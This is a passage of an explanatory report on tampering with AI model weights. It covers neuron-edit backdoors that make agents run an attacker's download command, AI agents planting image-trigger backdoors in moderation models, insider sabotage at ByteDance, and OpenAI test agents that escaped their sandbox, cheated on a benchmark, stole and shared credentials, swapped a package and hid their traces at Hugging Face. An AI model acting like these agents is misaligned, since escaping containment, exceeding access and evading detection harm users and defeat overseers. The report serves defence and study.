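| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% |

Only seven of the 23 examples used for Nemotron contained the trigger. Using more examples hardly improved the success rate on this model, but the edit then disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text less. The disturbance was about eight times as large with 23 examples as with 2,405.

These scores come from checking whether the edited model's most likely next words, at a fixed point in a recorded session, spelled out the whole command. In live use a model has to reach that point by itself, and it often picks its words partly at random, so the researchers also let Nemotron write freely for up to two turns. It produced the command in 98.9% of sessions with the trigger in the request and 98.7% of those with the trigger in later text. The researchers reported no such test for Qwen or Gemma.

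Free writing also produced the only observed leaks. With the trigger meant for later text, the command appeared in three of the 2,169 sessions that didn't contain the trigger (0.14%). The zeros in the table don't rule out a rate that high, because seeing no leaks in 2,169 sessions only shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.14%. An agent that leaked at that rate would issue the command once or twice in every thousand ordinary sessions, so anyone who logged its commands might notice before the trigger ever appeared.

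According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), one of the researchers posted a more complete demonstration of one case, a walkthrough in which a Nemotron model with ten edited neurons had to repair a web server. The model worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a connection error, and the model issued a command to download and run a script, which ran with full administrator rights inside the test environment and printed a banner.

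### Are the three models "equally vulnerable"?

The paper's abstract calls Qwen and Gemma "equally vulnerable", but the results don't support that for Qwen. With 23 examples, the attack succeeded about half as often on Qwen as on Nemotron, and with a hundred times as many examples it still failed in one session out of six. The Hacker News reports success rates of 51% to 99.5% for Qwen and Gemma across the different set-ups, some matching Nemotron's and others far lower.

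The lower numbers don't show that Qwen is more resistant either, because its edits were tested under harder conditions. The Nemotron sessions all used the same agent program. For Qwen and Gemma, Zeng and colleagues used two programs for the examples and added a third in the final test. Before that test, they tried the Qwen edits on further sessions with the same tasks and the same two programs as the examples, and the edits worked in 98% to 99% of them. In the final test, the success rate for triggers in later text was only 83.7%. Unfamiliar tasks don't explain the drop, because the rate on new tasks alone was 84.8%, so the third program may be the cause. On Nemotron, which was tested without a new program, the edits worked in every session based on new tasks. The experiments show that someone can plant this kind of backdoor in all three models, but not which model is easiest to backdoor.

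A success rate of 51% may still be enough for an attacker. If an agent comes across the trigger in five sessions, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the command appears at least once is 1 − 0.49⁵, or 97%.

The choice of trigger also affected how hidden these backdoors were. For the tests with triggers in later text, the researchers picked words that already occurred in about half of the agent sessions. This made it easy to collect test cases, but anyone who ran the edited model on the same tasks would soon have seen it misbehave. The trigger in the request was a fixed phrase that would rarely occur by chance, so it is a better model of a hidden backdoor. On Nemotron it worked at least as well, with a success rate of 98.8% or more even after 23 examples.

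### Benchmark scores before and after

Zeng and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with two backdoored versions on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks for agents. None of the requests contained the planted phrase.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
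| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Backdoor with trigger in the request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% |
| Backdoor with trigger in later text | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37, a drop of 4.5 percentage points. Under the formula given earlier, the standard error is 5.3 points for one such score and about 7.5 for the difference between two, so the drop could easily be chance. But a test this short could also miss a real loss of ten points, so it is weak evidence that the edit did no harm.

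The edit may have caused a small real loss, judging by the direction of the changes. The researchers also counted how many AIME problems each version solved at least once in eight attempts, which makes ten comparisons in all. The edited version did worse in nine and tied in the tenth. But the ten results aren't independent, because both versions were given the same problems, and some of the differences amount to one problem out of 30.

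Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, quotes Microsoft's statement that "the sleeper agent passes all evaluations". This is fair if it means that the scores wouldn't alarm anyone. A buyer who didn't know the original model's scores would see nothing odd about 42% on Terminal-Bench, and even a buyer who knew them would have no good reason to be suspicious. But it would be wrong to conclude that the edit left the model's abilities untouched. The benchmarks were also run only on Qwen, but the most striking success rate, 98.8% from 23 examples, came from a Nemotron edit that disturbed ordinary predictions about seven times as much as the Qwen edit did.

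### One edit for several agent programs

Agent programs accept commands in different formats. One reads them from a structured record with labelled fields, another from a marked block of text, and a command in the wrong format does nothing. Someone who uploads a tampered model can't know which program each user will connect it to.

Zeng and colleagues therefore tried to make one edit to Qwen work with several formats. The edit used 60 neurons, ten times as many as the edits in the main tests. They fitted it to examples in 15 formats and tried it on new tasks with three agent programs. The model produced the complete command in the right format in 74.8% of triggered sessions with mini-SWE-agent and 26.2% with Terminus 2, whose formats were both among the 15. The rate was 40.0% with SWE-agent, whose format was not among them.

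The unfamiliar format probably worked better than the familiar one because Terminus 2 requires stricter punctuation. In 88 of the 96 failures with Terminus 2, the model got every word of the command right and made a mistake only in the surrounding format. The 40% is a rough figure, since it represents 22 of 55 sessions, and the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 53%. The experiment shows that a backdoor can carry over to software its maker hadn't prepared for, but only some of the time, and with a larger edit than the headline of "fewer than ten neurons" suggests.

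### Agents that edit other models

TrojanMaxxing began with weight-space programming, a technique that researchers had developed for useful purposes. Someone gives an AI agent a goal in plain language, and the agent studies another model's weights and changes them directly, without training. Dabholkar and colleagues trace the idea to Takehi and colleagues, who earlier in 2026 had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit a small Qwen model to make it better at mathematics. Others used the technique to raise scores on other benchmarks.

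Backdoors soon followed. Penha used Google's Gemini to edit the same small Qwen model so that it answered an ordinary question about the weather with a reply the attacker had chosen. Another group tried the technique on small image networks and a text classifier. Dabholkar's team wanted to know whether it would also work with triggers hidden in images, which earlier research had found less reliable than text triggers.

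The researchers gave the work to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The agents were not allowed to train the target model, and they had no internet access, so they couldn't look up published attacks. Each agent had to design both the edit and a trigger too faint for people to see.

Three of the targets were content moderation models, which decide whether an image breaks a website's rules. The attacker wanted these models to accept forbidden images that had the trigger added. The success rate for these models is the share of rejected images that the model accepted once the trigger was added. The other two targets answer questions about text in images, and the backdoor made them give the same meaningless number whatever the document said.

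| Target model | Agent | Weights changed | Share of model | Attack success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Opus 5.5 | 23,757 | 0.003% | 93–98% | $22.52 |
| LlavaGuard | Mythos 5.2 | Stopped by safety filter | – | – | $8.34 |
| QwenGuard | Opus 5.5 | 712,463 | 0.019% | 98% or more | $15.07 |
| QwenGuard | Mythos 5.2 | 859,668 | 0.023% | 98% or more | $18.95 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Opus 5.5 | 632,831 | 0.015% | 98% or more | $9.80 |
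| ShieldGemma 2 | Mythos 5.2 | 13,829 | 0.0003% | 98% or more | $29.12 |
| PaliGemma | Opus 5.5 | 404,113 | 0.014% | 100% | $10 |
| Qwen2-VL | Opus 5.5 | 57,447 | 0.003% | 78–100% | $21 |

The ranges cover three sets of test images for each model. One of the moderation sets came with rules that the agents hadn't seen while editing, and the success rate was still at least 95%. This matters because someone who tampers with a public model doesn't know what rules a website will later give it.

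The edits hardly changed performance on clean inputs. The moderation models' scores changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the changes for the two models that read text were about a tenth as large. But the original moderation models scored only 0.67 on one set and around 0.5 on another, so people running a website that relied on them would be used to mistakes and might not notice a few more forbidden images.

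Averages did not show the full effect of the tampering. When Dabholkar and colleagues compared the original and tampered versions of QwenGuard image by image, about 3% of the ratings on ordinary images differed. Someone with a trusted copy of the original could have found the tampering by making the same comparison, without knowing the trigger.

The lowest success rate, 78%, was for Qwen2-VL on scanned receipts, because of the receipts' shape. The backdoor always worked on receipts less than one and a half times as tall as they were wide, but only 55% of the time on those two to three times as tall as they were wide. When it failed, the model still never gave the right answer. It produced a garbled version of the planted number, which a bookkeeper would question more readily than the planted number itself.

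The agents' edits varied widely in size, so a defender can't assume that a backdoor of this kind changes a typical number of weights. On ShieldGemma, one agent changed 46 times as many weights as the other and worked on a different part of the model, yet both backdoors succeeded almost every time. Compared with the seven-neuron Lazarus edit, the smallest edit changed about a sixth as many weights and the largest changed ten times as many.

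### What happens when someone compresses the model

Many people run quantized copies of models, in which the weights are rounded to lower precision. This rounding might erase a delicate edit, and some researchers have proposed it as a defence. Dabholkar and colleagues tested this defence by converting their backdoored models to 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

The backdoor Opus put in ShieldGemma still worked every time after quantization to either 8 or 4 bits. PaliGemma's backdoor worked on 96% of triggered images at 4 bits but on none at 8. In most other cases, quantization broke both the backdoor and the model. At 8 bits, QwenGuard produced malformed output for nearly all ordinary images, whichever agent had edited it, and only 2% of Qwen2-VL's answers matched those of the unedited model at the same precision. The unedited models all still worked after the same quantization, so a model that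 breaks when quantized is worth checking for tampering, though most users would probably blame the quantization.

Dabholkar's team concludes that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or destroys the model's usefulness, but one of their results is an exception. After conversion to 4 bits, the copy of QwenGuard that Opus had edited no longer responded to the trigger, and 98% of its ratings on ordinary images still matched the unedited model's. Quantization may therefore remove a backdoor by chance, but it is not a reliable defense.

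### How much skill it now takes

Editing a backdoor into a network used to take specialists. Hong and colleagues had to work out how to build one from individual neurons before they could write a program to do it. In 2026 AI agents did much of this design work. Zeng and colleagues write that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, found the central idea of Lazarus in February, running on the older Claude Opus 4.5. They call the discovery autonomous in one place and the result of "a targeted use" of the agent in another, so people evidently directed it to the problem. The team then shared the finding with security staff at Microsoft and elsewhere, and spent months testing it and developing defences before publishing.

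The TrojanMaxxing agents needed between one and two and a half hours for each moderation model, on a server with a single data-centre GPU. They worked out what each network's weights do and how to change them, which used to be the hardest part of planting a backdoor. The researchers wrote detailed instructions, supplied test images and built software that scored each attempt, and they knew the field well enough to judge the results. Given that work, Dabholkar's team is putting it a little too simply when it says that planting a backdoor is now a matter of "asking an agent to do it". Nobody has yet shown that a novice could do what the researchers did.

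An attacker who isn't an expert therefore needs access to a capable agent and write access to a model that other people will use. AI companies can restrict the agents. Anthropic's safety filters stopped the Mythos run on LlavaGuard after half an hour, before the agent had run the target model. They let the other seven runs finish, including the one in which Opus made the same kind of edit to the same model.

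A stricter filter would also block some legitimate work, because editing weights to improve a model looks much like editing them to plant a backdoor, and the purpose may be the only difference. Filters on a company's service also have no effect on open-weight agents that attackers run on their own machines. As open-weight agents catch up with the agents in the study, refusals by a few companies will matter less. The same skill also helps defenders, since agents helped to find the edits in both studies.

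### Why the damage depends on permissions

A Lazarus edit can force a model to write a short piece of text, but not a long one. If the model is part of an agent, the surrounding program runs the commands the model writes, whereas a chat window only displays them. A short command is enough to download a longer program from the attacker's server. That program runs on the victim's computer without the model and can do whatever the agent was allowed to do, so the harm depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on how many neurons the attacker changed.

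Those permissions are often broad. Zeng and colleagues write that two popular open-source agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, by default let an agent run commands, use the network and read stored passwords and keys. A backdoored model would then give the attacker roughly the same access as logging in remotely as the user. The attacker could read private files, copy the keys for other services and send all of it out over the network.

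Filtering what the agent reads doesn't solve the problem. In prompt injection, a more familiar attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document for the agent to follow, and a defender can at least search for them. A backdoor's instructions are already in the model's weights, so the text that triggers it can be ordinary, such as a date or the name of a server.

Limiting permissions helps even if nobody knows that the model has a backdoor. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their commands in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic, and requiring a person's approval for actions with serious consequences. Zeng's team says operators should also log commands, file changes and network connections.

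If the agent can't reach unknown servers, it can't download the second program or send stolen data to the attacker. If it has no passwords or keys, the attacker can't steal any from it. The agent could still delete or alter any files it is allowed to write to, so an isolated environment should hold only copies that the owner can do without.

These safeguards make agents less convenient. People use agents because they can leave them to work for hours, and an agent that stops for approval before every command can't do that. A programmer's agent also often needs network access to install software. Approval works only if the person giving it pays attention, and someone who has approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next one closely. Isolation and network limits don't depend on anyone's attention, so they are the better first step for agents that run unattended.

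None of this would have stopped the TrojanMaxxing backdoors. A moderation model doesn't run commands, so restricting its permissions wouldn't help. The harm comes from its wrong verdicts, so a website has to avoid relying on one model alone. It could send a sample of accepted images to human reviewers, or have an unrelated model check them, since a trigger designed for one model's edited weights probably wouldn't work on another.

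### Has anyone used it?

When Microsoft published the research on 10 November 2026, in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*, it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, as The Hacker News, Pogorelec and Kobie all reported over the next two days. TrojanMaxxing has also been only a laboratory exercise so far.

As with edited facts, this is only mildly reassuring. A backdoor set to activate on a future date would not have done anything noticeable yet. Ordinary malware is still easier for most criminals, but editing the weights makes more sense for an attacker who wants to stay hidden in a system that checks its software carefully. Pogorelec reports that an attacker could get the necessary write access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so models that a company builds for itself are also exposed. The Hacker News also names insiders as a risk.

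## An insider's sabotage at ByteDance, 2024

In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with the training of AI models. Unlike Lazarus and TrojanMaxxing, this was a real attack on a company by an insider. Tian admits stopping another intern's training jobs but denies the longer campaign that former colleagues describe. No source says that anyone altered the finished weights of a ByteDance model. The former colleagues do allege that he tampered with the weights of an outside model that one of their projects relied on.

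### The dismissal and the lawsuit

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern at ByteDance had disrupted training on more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reported that the company confirmed it had dismissed the intern but called the figures exaggerated. The intern had worked on its advertising technology team, and ByteDance said that its commercial projects, online services and large language models were unaffected. According to Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, the incident did not affect the project either, which is hard to reconcile with what ByteDance did next.

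In November ByteDance alleged in an internal notice that Tian, unhappy with how the team shared its resources, had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt a research project. It then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. According to Insurance Journal (2024), suing an intern is unusual in China, especially for so much. A company insider quoted in iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) said ByteDance had first left the matter to Tian's university. The insider said the company went to court because Tian kept blaming another intern and complained to the police of slander.

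The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract. It rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he also forfeited his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs. If so, the sum is a poor measure of the damage. ByteDance's appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026.

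Another insider received a harsher punishment than Tian. An algorithm engineer surnamed Wang, at a different company, was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison in what Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) calls Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model. The court also ordered Wang to pay the employer about 204,000 yuan, less than half of what Tian owed. In the United States, Banerjee and Aarne write that, to their knowledge, no court has tested whether the main computer-crime statute covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

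### Two accounts of what happened

In a podcast in October 2026, Tian said that another intern had been taking other people's computing time and stopping their jobs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. He said he therefore had GPT write a program to stop or freeze that intern's jobs. He used it about five times in ten days, according to Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*. He says he never touched anyone else's experiments.

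Less than a day later, former colleagues published a long statement that five of them backed by name. It alleges sabotage from March to July 2024, first of LlamaGen, an image generator that used fewer than 100 GPUs, and then of Goku, a much larger video project, according to Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026). iFeng checked three of the witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku paper, which supports the statement's authenticity but doesn't prove its claims.

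Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) points out that the statement is one side's account and that Tian had not answered it by 15 October. It also calls his explanation unconvincing, because LlamaGen was so small that nobody was monopolising the GPUs when its troubles began. This objection assumes that he sabotaged LlamaGen, which he denies. ByteDance's notice fits neither account exactly, since it covers two months, far longer than ten days but shorter than the period the colleagues describe.

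### Were any weights altered?

The company's accusations concern code and training jobs, but anyone who can change a training program's code can affect the weights it saves without opening a checkpoint. The team's own system would then produce the damaged checkpoint.

In the case of LlamaGen, the colleagues go further and allege that in March Tian submitted code that mixed random noise into the weights of T5. LlamaGen used T5, a text model that Google had trained and published, to turn captions into numbers that its image generator could use. Nobody suspected sabotage at the time, and LlamaGen trained badly until its lead researcher downloaded a fresh copy of T5 from Hugging Face.

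If this is true, it was weight tampering in the strict sense. Google's original was public, so a simple comparison of the two files' hashes would have revealed the difference. Nobody would have noticed the jump in error that Banerjee and Aarne expect from added noise, because the noise was in a supporting model whose error was not being tracked. The only symptom was that a different model learned poorly, which happens often in research.

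Tian also led a text-to-image project that used more than a thousand GPUs, and he gave colleagues a version of the model to test. They now allege that the test version was PixArt, an existing open-source model, and that they used it for months without knowing this. They also allege that the model in training was doing badly. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when iFeng published its report.

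### Faults that looked ordinary

Large training runs fail often without any sabotage. Huxiu cites Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is one every

54 × 24 / 419 = 3.1 hours

At Meta's failure rate per GPU, a run on 1,000 GPUs would stop about once every two days. Goku began with roughly as many GPUs as Tian's project. According to the former colleagues, its training at first broke down every day or two, about as often as Meta's figures would predict. Later it couldn't run for even two or three hours. Goku had received more GPUs by then, but it would have needed around 20,000 to fail that often at Meta's rate. This comparison doesn't prove sabotage, because new software is less reliable than Meta's, but it suggests that a team could watch its failure rate and investigate when it rises much faster than the number of GPUs.

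The Goku team investigated the failures around the clock, with staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle working in shifts and holding two handover meetings a day. The faults came and went, so when a run recovered after a change, nobody could be sure that the change had fixed it. Some researchers began to doubt their own judgement. The colleagues allege that Tian sat in on the meetings where they discussed the failures. An outside attacker would have had to break in to learn what was said there.

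On 30 July, someone looking into a faulty job happened to notice altered code on one machine. Its login records showed only two users, the machine's owner and Tian, who said he had wanted to study the code. The next day a colleague found a collection of suspicious programs in Tian's personal folder. The login records had not raised any alarm, but they narrowed the search to one person within hours once someone had a reason to read them. By then the interference had been going on since June, even on ByteDance's shorter timeline.

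### Grok's instructions

An insider can also change how a model behaves without altering its weights or training, by editing its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. This happened in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, xAI said that an employee had told Grok, without approval, to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X, and the account began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects.

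xAI called the May change unauthorised and said that the person had got around its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

Publishing prompts works well because readers can see what an added sentence is meant to do, and deleting the sentence undoes the change. If weights were published, outsiders could detect that a file had changed, but they couldn't tell what the change did by reading the weights. The May incident was also unusually easy to notice, since Grok's replies mentioned the subject to people who had asked about something else.

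### Safeguards for developers

Google DeepMind's advice to give people only the access they need is the obvious place to start. Engineers rarely need to change weights by hand, so a developer can give write access to the training program and withhold it from most staff. The ByteDance case shows that this isn't enough if the same staff can alter the program or the shared software it runs on, so access to those needs equally strict limits.

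Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve any change to the training data and any new model before it goes into use. They also recommend that someone independent then verify that the model in use matches the approved checkpoint. This check would have settled the question about PixArt. Their report leaves out sabotage of training software, although they consider it "quite plausible", so their approval rules don't explicitly cover the kind of attack ByteDance reported. Extending the rules to training code would be a natural step.

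A second approver helps only if they look closely. According to the former colleagues, the code that added noise to T5 was in ByteDance's internal code repository, where others could have read it. Requiring a second approver also fails if both people are involved in the sabotage, or if a senior manager can waive the requirement.

Logs need protection from the people whose actions they record. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that nobody can overwrite, such as write-once drives, and want developers to log who approved each release, which tests it passed and how the model should behave. For training itself, they would ideally record every step, including the weights before and after, the data used and the random numbers. They admit that storage would be a major obstacle. Each checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes up 840 gigabytes, so saving one at every step of a 100,000-step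 run would require 84 petabytes.

A cheaper option is to make training exactly repeatable. An auditor could then rerun a short stretch of it on a clean machine and compare the resulting weights, and any difference would point to altered code or faulty hardware. This would have helped the Goku team, which spent months on faults it couldn't reliably reproduce. But Banerjee and Aarne say the method needs more research.

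Insider-threat programmes typically combine background checks, monitoring for unusual access and a way to report concerns. Banerjee and Aarne list recruitment by a foreign state, ideology and personal grievance as likely motives. ByteDance and Tian both describe a grievance over how the team shared its GPUs. If Tian is right that people had complained and been ignored, a manager might have prevented the sabotage by settling the dispute, without any new security software.

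These measures slow research down, which Banerjee and Aarne think is a reason companies don't adopt them. If a system is divided among separate teams so that each understands only part of it, a few senior people still understand the whole system, and they are themselves a risk. An insider with the authority to approve and sign releases can also put a valid signature on a tampered model.

### What RAND's framework covers

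Several of the measures against theft in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* also make tampering harder.

| Measure | Does it also protect integrity? |
|---|---|
| Capping outgoing data | No |
| Limiting who may copy weights | Only if the limit also covers changing them |
| Keeping all copies on a few monitored systems | Yes, because there are fewer places to alter them |
| Confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted in memory during use | Partly, by keeping out the machine's administrators |
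| Insider-threat programmes | Yes |
| Hiring outside teams to test the defences | Yes, if they also try to change the weights |

The measures in the table cover access to weights better than access to training code, so an intern who can't copy any weights may still be able to ruin a training run. RAND's 2026 report on research know-how introduces insider-threat programmes at the third of its five levels. RAND thinks a company can probably reach that level while still operating much like an ordinary business. The top two levels add vetting to government standards. The experts RAND consulted rated weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible routes for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. They were judging how secrets leak, but the same weaknesses would help someone who wanted to alter a model.

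Leading developers have published few details about who can change their models' weights. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people had to authorise access to its model weights and that it had tightened its procedures for changing its systems. Both measures should hinder tampering, although the company presented them mainly as protection against theft. Its policy at the time did not require this level of security to stop sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2025 that many people have access to its weights but didn't say how many can alter them. RAND's 2026 report says only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower security levels.

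### Poisoning or direct tampering first?

Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning above direct tampering partly because outsiders can do it. Poisoning a larger model also doesn't necessarily take more data. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with anywhere from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Filters may miss poisoned data. In another study they cite, an AI judge couldn't pick out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used for training. The text gave users a way around the safety guardrails of its R1 model.

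Zeng and colleagues, who developed Lazarus, consider insiders with write access a present concern. The researchers' edits undermine Banerjee and Aarne's main reason for ranking direct tampering lower, that it leaves obvious traces. Changing seven neurons left no block of zeros and caused no clear damage on the benchmarks. An insider can also make such an edit after the developer has finished checking the data and testing the model, when it would be too late for poisoning.

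The two positions are closer than they look, and differ mostly over how much weight to give to attackers with no access at all. Banerjee and Aarne make an exception for model swaps, and an insider who edits seven neurons in a copy of a model and then installs the copy has carried out a swap. Their definition of data poisoning also includes poisoning the private data a company uses in the later stages of training, which usually requires inside access too. They suspect that companies underestimate this risk.

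Far more people can post poisoned text on the internet than have write access. But a developer can't control what strangers post, and nobody yet has a reliable way to filter trillions of words for poison. It can decide now who may change its checkpoints and training code, so restricting write access is probably the better place to start, even if poisoning is the greater danger. The same restrictions would cover the private training data, which an insider could poison.

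## The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were outsiders, unlike the ByteDance intern, who worked at the company whose training jobs he stopped. Within one weekend they had administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's internal systems. They ran on OpenAI models that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had changed any public model, but they held credentials they could have used to change some, and they briefly altered some of Hugging Face's private source code.

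### Why the agents were there

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents escaped their test environment and reached the internet. According to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), they guessed that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions and went looking for them in order to cheat. The summary of Hugging Face's timeline, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. A technical report by OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems, which run its public service, to 11 to 13 July.

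Agents looking for test answers have little reason to alter a model. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Whenever the agent gave the company's cloud systems a destructive command, it asked them only to simulate it.

The agents were less careful inside OpenAI. In a separate run that began on 9 July, one of them planted its own software package in an internal store under a trusted package's name, because this could have helped it complete its task. The substitution worked, although OpenAI found no evidence that anything later ran the planted copy. A model swap works the same way. The agents' restraint at Hugging Face is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done if changing a model had improved their score.

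### What they could have changed

On 10 July, before the agents got into the production systems, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the accounts had write access, then posted the credentials where other agents could use them. Anyone with these credentials could probably have replaced the owners' checkpoints, and the change would have looked like a normal update by the owner. The danger depended on whose accounts they were, which OpenAI doesn't reveal. An administrator at a large developer may have millions of users, far more than a student with two unused models.

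The agents got much further once they were inside. The table draws on OpenAI's report and on *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the longer document by the IT firm noze.

| What the agents reached | What they did | What the access could have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 41 machines that process datasets | Ran their own programs | Changing anything those machines could write to |
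| Internal clusters, which are groups of machines managed together | Gained administrator-level control and started their own programs | Altering or replacing the programs running there |
| A key that signs identity tokens | Forged a token and downloaded a user's private file | Posing as other users, as far as such tokens allowed |
| Source code | Downloaded four private repositories and changed code in a private repository | Getting altered code into a release, if nobody noticed |

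In their summaries of the damage, neither company says whether any of this included write access to the storage that holds public checkpoints. The agents recovered at least one working set of credentials for cloud storage, but OpenAI doesn't describe what was in that storage.

Access to source code may be more dangerous than access to any one model. Hugging Face publishes the software that many people use to download and load models. A tampered version could alter the weights in memory after a good download, or skip a check meant to catch a bad one. The agents opened a draft request to change the code and got an automated build system to run a small program that contacted an outside address. Someone or something then closed the request and deleted the changes. OpenAI says the changes never reached a release.

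The agents went from running a program on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours, over a Saturday and Sunday.

### How far "no evidence" goes

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had verified that its own software (its published packages and the images its servers run) was clean. It made a weaker claim about public models, datasets and Spaces (applications that users host on the site), saying only that it had found "no evidence of tampering".

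The difference makes sense because Hugging Face builds its own software, but users upload the models. The company knows what the hash of each software file should be, and noze reports that the hashes matched. For the models, Hugging Face can list every change to a repository during the attack, but a change made with a stolen token looks like any other upload, and often only the owner can say whether it was theirs. The company advised users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. If an owner never reviewed that activity, quite possibly nobody has checked whether the changes to their models were legitimate.

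A finding of no evidence also depends on how much evidence survived and whether investigators could read it. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding. The agents also tried to delete traces of their work, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation published in September. The 17,600 actions are the ones Hugging Face could recover, and there may have been others.

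The published accounts differ on whether the agents changed any source code. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had write access but found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate lines of work in a code repository). OpenAI says that the agents did modify a private repository, on a branch that was later deleted. Perhaps Hugging Face meant that no such changes remained. The discrepancy is small, since both companies say that nothing harmful reached the published software.

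In other ways the evidence is unusually good. Investigators of a break-in normally have only the victim's records, but here the organisation running the attackers also had records, published its own account and brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check the main findings. By 27 July Hugging Face was more definite than in its first statement, saying that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the benchmarks, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

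It therefore looks very unlikely that the agents tampered with a public model. But they could have tampered with the models in the 14 users' repositories, and those models stayed safe mainly because the agents were pursuing a different goal.

### Rebuilding, and what came out later

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its systems, a figure that isn't in the company's July disclosure.

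Rebuilding a server removes any programs that intruders have hidden on it, but it wouldn't repair an altered checkpoint, because the file would still be in storage and the rebuilt server would go on distributing it. After an attack that did reach the weights, the company would also have to work out which earlier versions were good and restore them.

The agents' activity on the machines gave them away. Hugging Face uses AI to sort through its security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the break-in. Several monitoring tools had picked up signs during the attack, but according to noze nothing put them together in time or treated them as urgent enough. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. This should help against another intruder who sets off many alerts, but someone who logs in with a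 stolen token and uploads one file would leave far fewer signs to detect.

The agents had also stored pieces of code and data in links made with a public link-shortening service. Swarm traces found these links and decoded more than 80,000 of the fragments, some of which contained stolen Hugging Face access keys. The links had been public for over two months. Hugging Face hadn't known about this list, but said that the contents duplicated material it had already seen and that it had revoked all the keys in July.

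On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found in the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It's unclear how long the others had stayed valid.

### What one altered file would do downstream

ThreatRoundup's scan in late November 2026 covered 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads in their study of the site's history up to August 2025. Some users account for more than one download, but the figure gives some idea of how far a bad file could spread.

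Suppose the agents had replaced a model that gets a million downloads a month on 11 July, and nobody had noticed until Hugging Face announced the break-in five days later. At a steady rate, the altered file would have gone out about

1,000,000 × 5/30 ≈ 167,000

times. Restoring the original would not repair any of those copies, and quantized or fine-tuned versions made from them could carry the change too.

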